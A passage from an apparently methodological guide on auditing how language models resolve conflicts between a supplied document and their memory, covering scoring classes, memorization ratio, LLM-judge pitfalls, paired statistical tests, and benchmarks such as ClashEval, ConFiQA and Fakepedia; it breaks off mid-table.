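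An auditor should report results for at least two prompts, one that gives the document priority (Passage-first) and one that lets the model's knowledge override it (Soft). On FutureBench's most recent questions, o4-mini and GPT-5.1 are almost identical under Passage-first, at 97.3% and 97.0%, but under Soft, o4-mini drops to 69.0% while GPT-5.1 stays at 92.7%. An auditor who used only Passage-first would miss that o4-mini is much more likely than GPT-5.1 to depart from a false passage when its instructions allow it. An audit of a particular product should include the prompt that product uses.

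## Scoring the answers

The model replies in free text, and the auditor has to turn those replies into counts. Every reply to an altered document falls into one of four classes. For the passage that moves Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Lublin, they look like this:

| Class | Example reply | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Warsaw" | $p_o$ |
| Substitute | "Lublin" | $p_s$ |
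| Other | "Paris" | $p_x$ |
| Abstention | "The passage doesn't say" | $p_a$ |

The original answer is the one that the unedited document supports, and on known items it is also the memory answer. The substitute is the document answer. The four shares add up to 1. An abstention counts as a failure here because the altered document does contain an answer. (On evidence-removed copies it is the right reply, and the pair scores DFAcc and SFAcc take care of that.)

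If the model remembers a wrong answer, that answer belongs in the first class, and a correct answer that matches neither its memory nor the document goes under "other".

Some replies name both answers, such as "The passage gives Lublin, but I believe she was born in Warsaw". *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a software tool returns the conflicting fact, puts these replies in a fifth class. The auditor can also ask for the final answer on its own line, classify that line, and record separately whether the reply mentions the conflict. If possible, a person should check for mentions of the conflict. In 118 replies from an earlier version of MemToC, annotators found 11 that acknowledged the conflict. A pattern matcher caught 2 of them, and a language model caught about 8 but wrongly flagged about 13 other replies.

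### Follow rate and memorization ratio

If $N$ is the number of altered documents and $n_s$ the number of substitute answers, then

$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{n_s}{N} = p_s, \qquad M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The follow rate uses every reply. The memorization ratio $M_R$, which Longpre and colleagues introduced, uses only the replies that give one of the two expected answers, and is the share of those that are original. It leaves out "other" answers and abstentions, so two very different models can have the same ratio. In this invented example, each model reads 500 altered documents about facts it knows:

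| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 (20%) | 20 (4%) |
| Substitute | 300 (60%) | 60 (12%) |
| Other | 60 (12%) | 300 (60%) |
| Abstention | 40 (8%) | 120 (24%) |
| Memorization ratio | 100 / 400 = 25% | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| Follow rate | 60% | 12% |

Model A gives the document answer five times as often as B, but the ratio alone makes them look equally faithful. B's ratio is also less certain because it rests on only 80 replies. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a single proportion, runs from 21% to 29% for A and from 17% to 35% for B. An auditor who reports the ratio should therefore print all four shares beside it.

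The ratio is still worth having, because a high abstention rate can make a model's preference hard to see in the raw shares. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave a model both an outdated and a current version of a fact, with a prompt that encouraged it to reply "UNKNOWN". On 74 questions it gave the outdated fact 16 times and the current one 11 times, declined 45 times, and said something else twice. The outdated share is only 22%, but it makes up 59% of the 27 replies that picked a version. (Here the outdated fact was in the prompt, not in the model's weights, but the arithmetic is the same.)

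### What hides in "other"

Model B's 300 "other" replies could mean that the edits confused it, that it invents answers, or that the scorer is too strict. The only way to find out is to read some. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers for each kind of edit, all of which had failed an exact comparison with both expected answers. For same-type swaps, they found:

| What the reply was | Number of 40 | Example |
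|---|---|---|
| The original in other words | 3 | "the astros" for the Houston Astros |
| The substitute in other words | 5 | "Amsterdam" for New Amsterdam |
| Another correct answer | 5 | Georgia State, a second college named in the passage |
| A random phrase from the passage | 7 | the number of farm workers, when asked about farmers |
| An invention | 19 | "the oiled bird" as the meaning of El Pollo Loco |
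| None of these | 1 | |

Eight of the 40 were in the wrong class. If model B's "other" replies had the same mix, its follow rate would rise from 12% to 19.5% and its memorization ratio from 25% to 30%. The five "other correct" answers are arguably the auditor's fault, because their documents support more than one answer.

The mix of "other" answers depends on the edit. After alias swaps, 16 of the 40 were rewordings of the original answer. After swaps to a different type of answer, which make the passage absurd, 26 of the 40 were invented. Many invented answers may therefore indicate that the edited documents are implausible. On questions from its training set, Longpre and colleagues' T5 model was less confident than with the unedited passage for 87% of its "other" answers, compared with 70% of its substitute answers.

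"Other" can include answers that a model remembered but did not give in the no-document probe. When both the tool and the model's earlier answer were wrong, Varlamov and colleagues' five models still gave the true answer in 0.7% to 5.3% of cases.

### Choosing a matching rule

The scorer has to decide whether "the astros" is the Houston Astros, and each of the usual rules gets some replies wrong:

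| Rule | A reply it gets wrong | What the rule records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "the astros", when the answer is "the Houston Astros" | Other |
| Containment | "It wasn't Lublin, whatever the passage claims" | Substitute |
| Multiple choice | "A close reading points to B" | Option A |
| Model as judge | "Bing Russell", when the altered reference is Bing Russell | Incorrect |

*Exact match* usually ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires identical strings, so it penalizes models that reply in sentences rather than in two or three words. A more lenient method measures word overlap, usually as F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the reply and the expected answer. One reply in MemToC is "McLean Stevenson played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in 'M\*A\*S\*H'". It has nine words, including both words of the expected answer,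 so F1 is 4/11, or 0.36, and a scorer that requires 0.5 would reject it. When Varlamov and colleagues rescored a pilot run by word overlap instead of first extracting the answer, the measured rate at which the model followed a wrong tool fell from 47% to 6%.

*Containment* handles long replies by searching for the answer anywhere in the text. It ignores negation, and it may find both answers in the same reply. It also misses synonyms: in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, it classified "goalie" as "other" because the expected answer was "goaltender".

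With *multiple choice*, a program still has to find the chosen letter in the model's answer. Varlamov and colleagues repaired their matcher after seeing the results, under a rule they had set in advance, and one of their planned tests went from fail to pass. The format also hides two of the four classes, because a model that would have invented an answer or declined has to pick "Lublin" or "Warsaw" unless the list includes an option such as "neither".

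A *model as judge* handles synonyms, negation and long replies, but it can rely on its own memory instead of the reference. Lee and colleagues found this when they swapped reference answers. In the Bing Russell example, which asked who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, GPT-4o dismissed the reference as incorrect in its reasoning.

With randomly swapped references on one set of questions, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the replies that matched the swapped reference. If such a judge scored model A's 300 substitutes, it would accept about 80, and the follow rate would drop from 60% to 16%. Other judges accept replies they should reject. On the same questions, Qwen-3-4B in thinking mode accepted 96.2% of the matching replies, but it also accepted 29.3% of the replies that gave the original answer. On science questions, it accepted 76% of the replies that gave the original answer. This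 judge would count many answers from memory as answers from the document, and so overstate how often a model follows the document.

A better prompt helps only partly. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference cut its accuracy loss from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason first raised the loss to 40.3 points with random swaps but reduced it with plausible ones. A newer judge may help more, since the swaps barely affected GPT-5.

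The auditor has to check the judge on altered documents, because unedited ones rarely reveal whether it ignores the reference and relies on its own knowledge. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash against ordinary reference answers and found a single error, which the judge made by doing this. The judge's knowledge usually agrees with an ordinary reference, so relying on it rarely causes a wrong verdict.

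It seems safest to use string rules for the easy replies and a judge only for the rest. Varlamov and colleagues ask for the answer on a marked final line, extract it, and compare it with the accepted forms of each candidate answer. They use a language model only for abstentions that the rules can't resolve. Checked against 167 human labels, the rules alone identified every reply that followed the tool and 94% of those that kept the memory answer, but only 71% of abstentions. At that rate, they would misclassify about 12 of model A's 40 abstentions. When the auditor needs a judge, she can withhold the question and ask only whether the reply names Lublin, Warsaw, both or neither, which leaves less room for the judge's own view of the answer to affect the score.

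### When the judge creates the effect

Judges are hardest to avoid when the model writes whole sentences and the score is a rating. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine open models turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics into prose. Some lists were true, and in others the researchers had replaced names, dates and places with others of the same type. A judge then rated how faithful each text was to its list, from 1 to 5.

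Their primary judge, Kimi K3, scored the texts from altered lists 0.049 points lower on average than those from the matching true lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts and found a drop of 0.177, more than three times as large. If the researchers had used only DeepSeek, they could have reported that models resist facts they don't believe, but the drop in Kimi's scores is barely large enough to report.

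They preferred Kimi because it agreed better with people. They measured agreement by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily. On 540 texts they had used to tune the judging prompt, Kimi scored 0.71 and DeepSeek 0.56. On 108 fresh texts, Kimi stayed at 0.71 and DeepSeek fell to 0.35, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt on DeepSeek. Its scores on the first sample had been within one point of the human ones 81% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether the errors favour one condition.

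Kimi's errors favour true lists, where its scores exceeded the human annotators' by 0.35 points, compared with only 0.16 on altered ones. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the drop its scores showed from true to altered lists, so even that small drop may come from the judge. The annotated sample deliberately included more low-scoring texts than usual, so these gaps may not apply exactly to the full set. An auditor should therefore compare judge and human scores separately for unedited and altered documents, and shouldn't tell the judge which is which. When Kochelka and colleagues told the judges, DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.148 and agreed less with the human ones, while Kimi's moved no more than they might on a rerun.

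An average rating can also hide the memory answers that the test is meant to find. When given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. This is clearly a memory answer, but it barely affects an average over thousands of texts. If the auditor knows which facts she edited, she can still use the four classes by looking for each fact in the text.

### Comparing two conditions on the same items

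Suppose that the auditor wants to know whether a new instruction makes model A follow its documents more often. She runs the same 500 altered documents under both instructions, and the follow rate rises from 300 (60%) to 325 (65%). These are invented numbers again. Because the items are the same, she can line up the replies:

| | Document answer, new instruction | Any other reply, new instruction |
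|---|---|---|
| **Document answer, old instruction** | 280 | 20 |
| **Any other reply, old instruction** | 45 | 155 |

On 435 items the result is the same both times, so they don't help to show which instruction is better. The evidence is in the 65 items that switched. Let $b = 45$ be the number that switched to the document answer and $c = 20$ the number that switched away from it. If the instruction made no difference, each switch would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form, with a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

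$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(25 - 1)^2}{65} \approx 8.9$$

A value above 3.84 would come up by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as large as 8.9 only about 0.3% of the time.

The formula is an approximation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead when fewer than 25 items have switched. If 7 items switch one way and 1 the other, the auditor can't rule out chance, because eight tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 18 times in 256, or 7% of the time.

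The test doesn't show how large the effect is, so she also needs an interval. With $n$ items, the difference and its approximate 95% range are

$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b - c)^2/n}}{n} = 5.0 \pm 3.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

or 1.9 to 8.1 points. Had she treated the two runs as unrelated samples, the range would have been about −1 to 11 points, and she would have missed the effect.

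This assumes 500 separate questions. If she asks each question in several wordings or uses several edits of the same document, the replies aren't independent and the range comes out too narrow. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) accounts for this with a bootstrap, which draws whole questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with, then recalculates the difference. It repeats this 4,000 times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated differences form the interval. An auditor who runs many comparisons should also expect some to look significant by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest of $m$ p-values to be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on.

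Some answers change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 twice with the same prompt on 18 flawed problems. The total moved only from 9 to 8, but 7 of the 18 verdicts changed. Running one condition twice gives the auditor a baseline for how many answers to expect to change without an edit.

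Individual replies can also change while the totals stay equal. One of Varlamov and colleagues' models declined to answer 88% of the time after either of two tool errors, yet 84 of its 542 replies changed class between the two errors. McNemar's test detects only a net shift, so she should report $b$ and $c$ as well as the result. Better still, she can print a table with the four classes as rows for one condition and as columns for the other. It would show, for instance, whether the 45 gains had been memory answers or abstentions.

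To claim that two conditions are the same, the auditor has to set a margin in advance and show that the difference lies inside it. A non-significant result isn't enough. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a margin of 2 percentage points. The standard test requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin. With 500 items, 13% of which switch here, the interval extends 2.7 points either side of the observed difference, so it can't fit within a 2-point margin even if that difference is zero. The auditor would need about 880 items for it to fit in that case.

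## Choosing a benchmark and reading its results

GPT-4o gave the document's answer for 61% of the false documents in one benchmark and 12% in another. The two benchmarks use different questions, edits, prompts and scoring rules, so an auditor can't compare her follow rate with a published one until she knows how the published test works.

The first figure comes from ClashEval. The second comes from ConFiQA, which Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built from facts about popular subjects. A third set, Fakepedia, comes from Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, and consists of short encyclopedia-style passages about false facts. These are the main sets that pit a document against a model's memory:

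| Set | Size | Source of questions | Edit | Answer format | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted Natural Questions (2021) | No fixed size, since a program makes the items | Questions people typed into a search engine | Swaps the answer for another name | Short free text | Document answer |
| ConflictQA (2023) | Differs by model (9,544 PopQA items for GPT-4) | Mainly PopQA | New passage for a false answer | Multiple choice | Neither, it reports the memorization ratio |
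| Fakepedia (2023) | 6,090 direct and 5,340 two-step passages | Facts that GPT-2 XL knew | New passage for a false answer | Two options | Document answer |
| ClashEval (2024) | About 1,280 questions, with 3 or 10 edits each | Drug pages, news, Olympic records, Wikipedia | Changes the value by set amounts | Short free text | True answer |
| FaithEval, counterfactual part (2024) | About 1,000 | School science questions | New passage for a false answer | Three to five options | Document answer |
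| ConFiQA (2024) | 18,000 in three equal parts | Wikidata facts about popular subjects | True passage with names swapped afterwards | Free text | Document answer |

### How the newer sets work

Monea and colleagues started with 27,610 facts and kept the 5,327 for which GPT-2 XL, a small early model, ranked the true answer first. For each fact, they chose the four false answers of the same kind to which GPT-2 XL assigned the lowest probability. GPT-3.5 then wrote a passage for each false fact. Annotators read 100 of these passages and judged that 79% stated the false fact without supporting the true one. After automatic filters removed the worst passages, the share rose to 97% in a fresh sample.

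One printed example names Nintendo as the developer of iOS 8 but also mentions iPhones, iPads and a partnership with Apple. A model that answers "Apple" might have taken that answer from the passage.

In the two-step version, the model has to infer the false fact from two statements in the passage. For example, one passage says that Yahoo made the system software of the Wii U, a games console, and ends by saying that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer, which implies that Yahoo made the iPod Nano.

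Monea and colleagues also ran the questions without a passage, and every model picked the true option at least 91.9% of the time. A wrong choice with the passage therefore usually means the model had a competing answer available. The format's weakness is that it lists the true answer as one of the two options, which may help the model recall it.

ConFiQA has three parts, each with 6,000 questions. The *single-hop* part changes one fact and asks about it. Questions in the *multi-hop* part require a chain of two to four facts, one of which is false. In the *multi-conflict* part, every fact in the chain is false. One multi-conflict question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The passage says that Moore is American and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States, so the document answer is Komšić. The original answer is Charles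 III.

These are some of Bi and colleagues' results, as percentages of document answers and original answers:

| Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Multi-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 / 25.6 | 45.4 / 26.8 | 38.8 / 24.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.3 / 29.0 | 43.0 / 33.7 | 35.3 / 28.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.4 / 48.3 | 17.3 / 41.3 | 21.1 / 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.1 / 56.7 | 8.1 / 48.6 | 1.6 / 30.3 |

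GPT-4o's memorization ratio on the multi-conflict part is 94.8%, but that excludes the 68% of its replies that gave neither expected answer. Some of those replies may come partly from memory. For example, a model that follows the document on Moore's American citizenship but relies on memory for who was president when it was trained will answer "Joe Biden". Others may be reasoning errors. An auditor who uses this part should score each link of the chain separately, or at least list the answers a model would reach by following the document on some links and not others.

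The scoring also counts a reply as a document answer only if it doesn't negate that answer or mention the original one, so a model that gives the document answer and then corrects it gets no credit. Exact match is not useful here, because no model scored above 4.5% on any part.

FaithEval's counterfactual questions come from a school science test. One asks why a tree branch floats on water. Its passage claims that wood is magnetic, and the expected answer is "Wood is magnetic". Ming and colleagues accepted a passage if it contained all the words of the new answer, a rule that had agreed almost perfectly with human judgment in a pilot. Still, a model could accept that wood is magnetic and reasonably doubt that this is why the branch floats.

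### Training, familiarity and retrieval in 2021

The oldest of these results come from Longpre and colleagues, who trained T5 models of four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on Natural Questions. On questions that were in the training set or whose answers appeared in it, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest.

The familiarity of the questions mattered as much as size. For one model, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training and 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. So these experiments mostly measured how well a model remembered its latest training set. A current model has usually learned the competing answer in its much larger general training, so the 2021 percentages don't apply to it.

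The ratio also depended on the quality of the retrieved passages used in training. Longpre and colleagues trained models on progressively lower-ranked search results, and the ratio rose as fewer of the passages contained the answer. This makes sense because a model that is rewarded for the right answer when the passage doesn't contain it has to learn to answer without the passage. When the training passages always contained the answer, the ratio stayed very low.

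They also tested models that can only copy a phrase from the passage. These almost never gave the original answer, since the edit had removed it, but at least 15% of their answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. An edit can therefore disrupt even a model that has no way of stating a remembered answer.

### Plausibility and confidence in ClashEval

Longpre and colleagues found early on that the choice of substitute affects whether a model follows an edited document. When they replaced a number or date with a name, their T5 model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. ClashEval measured this effect by changing values by small and large amounts and recording how sure the model had been of its own answer.

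Its main results separate two situations. In the first, the model was right without the document and the document is false. In the second, the model was wrong and the document is true. The figures are percentages:

| Model | False document: document answer | False document: model's own answer | True document: document answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
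| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |

The same paper lists a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, half of the 60.8% above. The figures for all six models are halved in this way, apart from rounding, so the paper seems to divide by the number of cases in both situations combined. Its "accuracy" is the average of the last two columns. A model that always followed the document would score 50%, as would one that always ignored it, so Llama 3's 50.0% is no better than either fixed rule.

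**Plausibility.** Wu and colleagues plotted the share of document answers against how far the altered value was from the starting value. For quantities they used a logarithmic scale,

$$d = \left|\log \frac{v_{\text{document}}}{v_{\text{start}}}\right|$$

so that a tenth of a dose and ten times the dose are equally far away. For years they counted the years, and for names and places they used the three grades of edit. The better models on this benchmark adopted fewer false values at small distances, and their rate also fell faster as the distance grew. At equal distances, Claude Opus adopted false values 30% less often than GPT-4o.

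The starting value isn't entirely clear. It is the model's own answer in the text but the true value in a caption. These differ whenever the model is wrong, as in the olanzapine example, where GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg and the true one was 30 mg. The model accepted 45 mg but rejected 12 mg, although 12 is nearer to its own answer and 45 is nearer only to the true value. One question isn't enough to show which starting value was used, so an auditor who copies the method should calculate both distances.

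**Confidence.** Wu and colleagues also asked each question without a document and took the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. They sorted the answers into ten bins from 0 to 1 and fitted a straight line through the rates at which the model then followed the document:

$$\text{follow rate} \approx a + b\,\bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability. The slope $b$ was negative in all six subject areas and lay between about −0.1 and −0.45. With the steepest slope, raising the model's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the follow rate by 36 percentage points. With the shallowest, it lowers it by 8. Only three of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, gave the probabilities needed for this.

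A probability of 0.8 means different things in different models. Llama 3 had an average probability of 0.73 and got 22.8% of the questions right without a document, while GPT-4o had an average of 0.68 and got 46.7% right. Confidence helps predict which documents a single model will follow, but it isn't a good way to match questions across models.

The two relations may also overlap, because a model is most confident about well-known facts, and a false value for a well-known fact probably looks less plausible. ClashEval doesn't separate these effects, since it fits each line separately. An auditor could do so by grouping questions by confidence and comparing small and large edits within each group.

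Together, the relations partly explain why GPT-4o's rate is much lower on ConFiQA than on ClashEval. ConFiQA uses famous subjects, which a model is likely to be sure about, and replaces the answer with any other name of the same type. Many of ClashEval's edits are small and concern obscure facts. ClashEval's standard prompt also doesn't ask for strict faithfulness. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use its judgment, the line started lower and fell more steeply than when they told it to follow the document strictly.

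These results come from tests that gave the model one document at a time, which matters when testing a system that retrieves several. GPT-4o adopted 58.2% of the false values with one document (60.8% in the main results) and 38.3% when Wu and colleagues added four related documents. Some of the added documents may have contained the true value. Adding documents changed Claude Opus's results little when the original document was false, but when that document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the model gave the document's answer 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

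### The gap between original and altered passages

Many benchmark papers report a single large gap between two scores. In the best-known example, Ming and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3% of FaithEval's science questions without a document. With a counterfactual document, it gave the false answer that the document supported only 47.5% of the time, so the two figures count different answers. *HalluLens* (2025) repeats the usual interpretation of the gap, that models go back to common sense when a document contradicts it.

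The newest figures, from October 2026, show that the gap hasn't gone away. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* gave 39 model configurations the same ConFiQA questions with true passages and with altered ones. Gemma-4-31B gave the expected answer for 85.5% of the true passages and 42.1% of the altered ones, and Qwen3.6-27B without thinking for 88.4% and 47.4%. The last two columns below divide the remaining replies to altered passages, in percent:

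| Model | True passage: expected answer | Altered passage: expected answer | Altered: declined | Altered: any other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.5 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking off | 88.4 | 47.4 | 12.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking on | 89.6 | 54.2 | 4.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.4 | 34.5 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.7 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 15.0 |
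| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking on | 88.2 | 48.4 | 0.5 | 51.1 |

The gap has several possible sources, and only some of them involve Gemma discounting documents that contradict it. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that Gemma discounts about half of those documents.

Qwen3-8B declined to answer 13.9% of the questions with true passages and 45.8% with altered ones, which accounts for 32 points of its 43-point gap. It may have declined because the altered passages conflicted with its memory, but it did not answer those questions from memory. For Gemma, declining accounts for only about 4 points.

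Memory also raises the score on true passages. Suppose that a model finds the answer in a passage with probability $r$, and that when it fails to, it can answer from memory with probability $k$. If it never distrusts a document, its scores are

$$\text{true passages} = r + (1-r)k, \qquad \text{altered passages} = r$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $k = 0.7$, these rates are 88% and 60%, a gap of 28 points without any distrust of the document. For good models reading short factual passages, $r$ is probably much higher than 0.6. On ClashEval, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 90.3% of the time when the document was true and its own answer was wrong, so poor reading can't explain much of its failure to adopt false values there. Poor reading may explain more with weaker models or longer passages.

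Bad edits could also explain part of the gap. ConFiQA's program handles aliases and different forms of a name, but PFaithBench's human check covered the evidence-removed copies, not whether the altered passages support the new answer. For a rough idea of the damage, Longpre and colleagues found that graders' agreement with the recorded answer fell from 91% to 82% after same-type swaps. If Gemma's score had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 77% on altered passages, which would account for 8 or 9 of the 43 points, or a fifth of the gap. This estimate uses an error rate from another dataset, but Bi and colleagues' results also suggest that the damage is limited. After training on this kind of question, one of their models gave the document answer to 92.3% of the single-hop questions, so most of those passages must contain it in a form a model can find.

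A passage can contain both the new answer and evidence against it. ConFiQA deliberately leaves accurate descriptions, such as Camila Cabello's birth in Havana, around the altered facts, so a model that gives the original answer may be basing it on evidence in the text. Asking people only to find the new answer in the passage will not reveal this conflict.

Another cause of the low scores seems to lie in the test itself rather than in the models. None of the 39 configurations got above 54.2% on altered passages. With thinking on, the six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all scored between 48.0% and 50.2%. If memory were the main obstacle, the smallest model should have followed more of the documents than the largest, because it surely knows far fewer answers.

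One possible cause is the judge, a language model that labels each reply as correct or wrong. Lee and colleagues showed that some judges reject replies that match an altered reference, which would lower every model's score on these passages but not on true ones. Bi and colleagues used string matching instead to get their 92.3%. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because PFaithBench classes ConFiQA as a single-hop set but may not have drawn its 791 questions only from ConFiQA's single-hop part. Rescoring the replies by string matching would quickly show whether the judge is the cause.

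The conflict may still affect the model's answers. On Fakepedia, GPT-4 Turbo picked the document answer for 1% of the direct passages with a plain prompt and 28% when told to use only the passage. The passages were the same both times, so bad passages can't explain the 27-point change. Bad edits don't easily explain ClashEval's slopes either, since the same kind of edit succeeded more often when the model's confidence had been lower.

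An auditor can measure the effect of memory more directly by testing altered passages about facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. If the model follows 80% of the passages about unknown facts and 45% of those about known facts, the 20% of failures on unknown facts come from errors in reading, editing and scoring, and the 35-point difference is a fair estimate of the additional failures caused by memory. She should match the two groups for length and type of answer, because unknown facts tend to be obscure and their passages may be harder.

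### Whether larger models follow less

Bi and colleagues conclude that models follow documents less as they get larger and better trained, though they add that the claim needs more experiments. Their only comparison in which size alone changes is between Llama 2 7B and 13B, where the share of answers that followed the document on the single-hop part fell from 61.5% to 55.3%. The other comparisons change the training, the data and the developer along with the size, and OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of the models tested.

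Monea and colleagues tested the same two Llama 2 models and found the opposite. These are the shares of document answers, in percent, from the smallest model to the largest:

| Models | Test | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Document answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Fakepedia, told to use the passage | 7, 13, 70 | 22, 84, 90 |
| Llama 2 | ConFiQA, single-hop | 7, 13 | 61.5, 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | PFaithBench, altered ConFiQA | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 6.2, 18.2, 29.6, 30.3 |
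| Qwen3, thinking off | PFaithBench, altered ConFiQA | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 43.6, 40.2, 36.9, 39.2, 51.5, 47.8 |
| Gemma 2 | PFaithBench, altered ConFiQA | 2, 9, 27 | 34.0, 48.7, 44.0 |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | PFaithBench, altered ConFiQA | 7, 32 | 23.9, 40.6 |

The rates rise with model size in the Llama 3 and Olmo families and rise and fall in Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The Phi-4 family does fit the claim that larger models are less faithful, with 35.0% for the mini version and 27.3% for the full one. FaithEval makes the weaker claim that larger models aren't necessarily more faithful.

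Differences in format may partly explain why the results for Llama 2 disagree. The 7B model scored 22% on Fakepedia when choosing between two options. When Monea and colleagues had a 7B Llama 2 complete a sentence instead, it gave the document's answer for 58.9% of the same kind of passage, close to its score on ConFiQA. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the low starting score in the first row may be due as much to the multiple-choice format as to how the model uses documents.

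Increasing model size also may not always change the results in the same direction. A larger model has memorized more answers, so more of the altered documents conflict with them, but it is also better at reading the passage and following an instruction to rely on it. Which effect is larger depends on the questions and the prompt. The T5 models of 2021 had been trained to answer one set of questions, and the larger ones had memorized more of it, so memorization had the larger effect. In the Llama 3 family, the 1B model gave the expected answer for only 21.5% of the true passages, so the rise from 6.2% mostly reflects better reading.

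An auditor can't safely assume that larger models follow documents either less or more closely than smaller ones. To find out whether size makes a difference among the models she is choosing between, she should pick documents about facts they all know, check that the models do about equally well on the unedited versions, and then test them on the altered ones.

### Which set to use

The best choice depends on how the product will use documents. ClashEval suits a system that is supposed to catch wrong doses or dates, and an auditor can reverse its scoring to measure how often a model follows the document. ConFiQA's multi-hop part suits documents that require combining statements to find the answer, such as a contract that defines a term in one clause and uses it in another. FaithEval is useful beyond its counterfactual part because it also has about 2,400 questions whose documents lack the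 answer and 1,500 whose documents disagree with each other. Fakepedia is the easiest to score because the model chooses between two options, but few real users ask questions that way.

An auditor working with contracts or patient records will usually learn more from copies of her own documents with details replaced than from any of these published benchmarks. She can then use a published benchmark to check her method. If she runs a model from the original paper on the original questions and gets a very different result, something in her prompt or scoring has changed the test.

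The published scores also become outdated. ClashEval's news questions come from March 2024, when the models it tested could answer at most 11% of them without the article, and ConFiQA includes heads of state, some of whom have since left office. The auditor should therefore rerun the no-document probe before comparing a new model with those scores.

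## Checking whether training made a model more faithful

Developers who claim that training has made a model more faithful usually cite a higher benchmark score. An auditor can check the claim by running the whole test on the model from before the training and again on the trained model. She keeps the questions, documents, instruction, settings and scoring rules the same, so that only the training differs.

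### Four versions of every item

She asks each question with the original document, an altered one, an evidence-removed one, and none at all. If the model has become more faithful, the results should look like this:

| Condition | After training | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | Accuracy holds or rises | The model has learned to avoid familiar answers, or reads worse than before |
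| Altered document | The follow rate rises | The model answers from memory as often as before |
| Evidence-removed document | Abstention holds or rises | The model has learned to produce an answer from any text |
| No document | The memory answers stay the same | The model follows documents only because it has forgotten the competing answers |

The main measure, the share of altered documents a model follows, can rise for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness, such as forgetting. Suppose a model knows the original answers to 500 questions and follows the altered document on 60% of them. Training then makes it forget 300 of those answers. It now follows the document on 95% of those 300 questions, because it no longer remembers a conflicting answer, and still on 60% of the other 200. The overall rate has risen to 81%, but the model is no more likely than before to follow a document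 that contradicts its memory.

To catch this, the auditor runs the no-document probe on the model before training, chooses the items from the results, and uses the same items for both runs. She repeats the probe after training so she can report a separate follow rate for the items the model still answers the same way from memory. Longpre and colleagues instead chose the items separately for each model, keeping the questions it answered correctly from the unedited passages, so their before-and-after figures cover partly different questions.

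She also needs to know what a simpler change would have achieved. On ConFiQA's single-hop questions, Bi and colleagues raised Llama 2 7B's share of document answers from 61.5% to 77.3% with a better prompt and to 92.3% with training, so the prompt alone achieved about half of training's gain. The same prompt didn't help Llama 3 8B. She can also compare the trained model with a copy given the same amount of training on unedited documents, which shows how much of the gain comes from the edits.

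### A higher follow rate with fewer items passed

Model A, from the scoring example, followed 300 of its 500 altered documents (60%). Suppose that a developer trains it and the follow rate rises to 450 (90%). On evidence-removed copies of the same documents, abstention falls from 250 (50%) to 150 (30%). These invented results look different when the auditor lines up the replies to each pair of documents:

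| Altered document | Evidence-removed copy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it | Declines | 150 | 130 |
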